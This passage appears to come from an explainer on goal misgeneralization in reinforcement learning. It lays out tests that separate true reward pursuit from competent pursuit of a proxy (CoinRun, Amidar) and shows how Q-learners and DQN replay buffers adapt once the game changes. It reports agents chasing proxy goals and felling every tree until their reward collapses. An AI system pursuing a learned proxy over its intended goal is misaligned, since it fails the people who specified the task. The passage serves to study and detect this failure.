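The method classified all three correctly, but the researchers had written the paths themselves instead of taking them from trained agents. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

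For a game like *CoinRun*, simpler tests can distinguish between the outcomes. In the first three tests, the coin is no longer at the end of the level.

| Test | Pursuit of reward | Competent pursuit of a proxy | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the coin far from the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the end | Reaches neither reliably |
| Make the moved coin invisible | Finds it less often | Acts as before | No consistent effect |
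| Move the end and leave the coin | Still goes to the coin | Goes to the new end | No consistent effect |
| Put both in their usual places on a new level | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails if it has lost its skill |

The last test controls for skill. Without it, an agent that can't climb to a coin on a high platform might appear to ignore coins. Shah and colleagues add a stricter requirement that the agent can learn the intended task in the new setting after only a little further training.

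By these criteria, the *CoinRun* agents competently pursued a proxy, while Witty and colleagues' *Amidar* agent broke down, often standing still until an enemy caught it. Lower scores alone don't show whether the agents in most of the HackAtari games, or the agent tested with an altered *Amidar* score display, pursued a proxy or broke down. In *Pong*, an agent that uses the opponent's paddle to find the ball may still be trying to hit the ball, so its proxy would be a cue to the ball's location rather than a different goal.

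Behaviour can also fall between these outcomes. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a grid world with monsters, where shields gave protection but no reward. Agents trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step games, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed when they could have been collecting apples. They shifted partly towards apples, but less than agents trained on the longer games. For a DQN, a researcher could measure such mixed behaviour by recording the difference between the Q-values for approaching the apple and the shield, since the greedy action shows only which is larger.

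### When training continues

All of these tests freeze the network. If training continues after the game changes, new rewards can correct the estimates, and an agent that first followed a proxy may learn to pursue the real source of reward. Its later success therefore doesn't show that it had learned the right goal in the original game.

Whether a Q-learner adapts to the swap depends on exploration. Suppose its estimates start at 1 for the left lever and 0 for the right, and each pull moves that lever's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward received. After the swap, the estimate for left shrinks with each failure but stays above 0, so a purely greedy agent never switches. If the agent tries the right lever once by chance, the estimate for right rises to 0.1, and the agent switches once the left lever has failed 22 times.

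A DQN's replay memory slows the process further. If it holds a million steps from the old game, only 1 percent of its contents will be new after 10,000 steps of the new game. At that point, about a quarter of 32-step batches will contain any new data. In the corridor example, the old data is compatible with the correct weight, but it dilutes the evidence against the wrong ones.

An agent can also do lasting damage before its estimates improve. Shah and colleagues trained V-MPO agents without resets in a grid world where they earned a point for each tree they felled, and trees grew back faster when more were standing. As the agents got better at felling, they cleared almost all the trees and then earned nearly nothing for a long time. They eventually learned to leave enough standing for the rest to grow back. When the minimum regrowth rate was zero, the agents felled every tree and never recovered.
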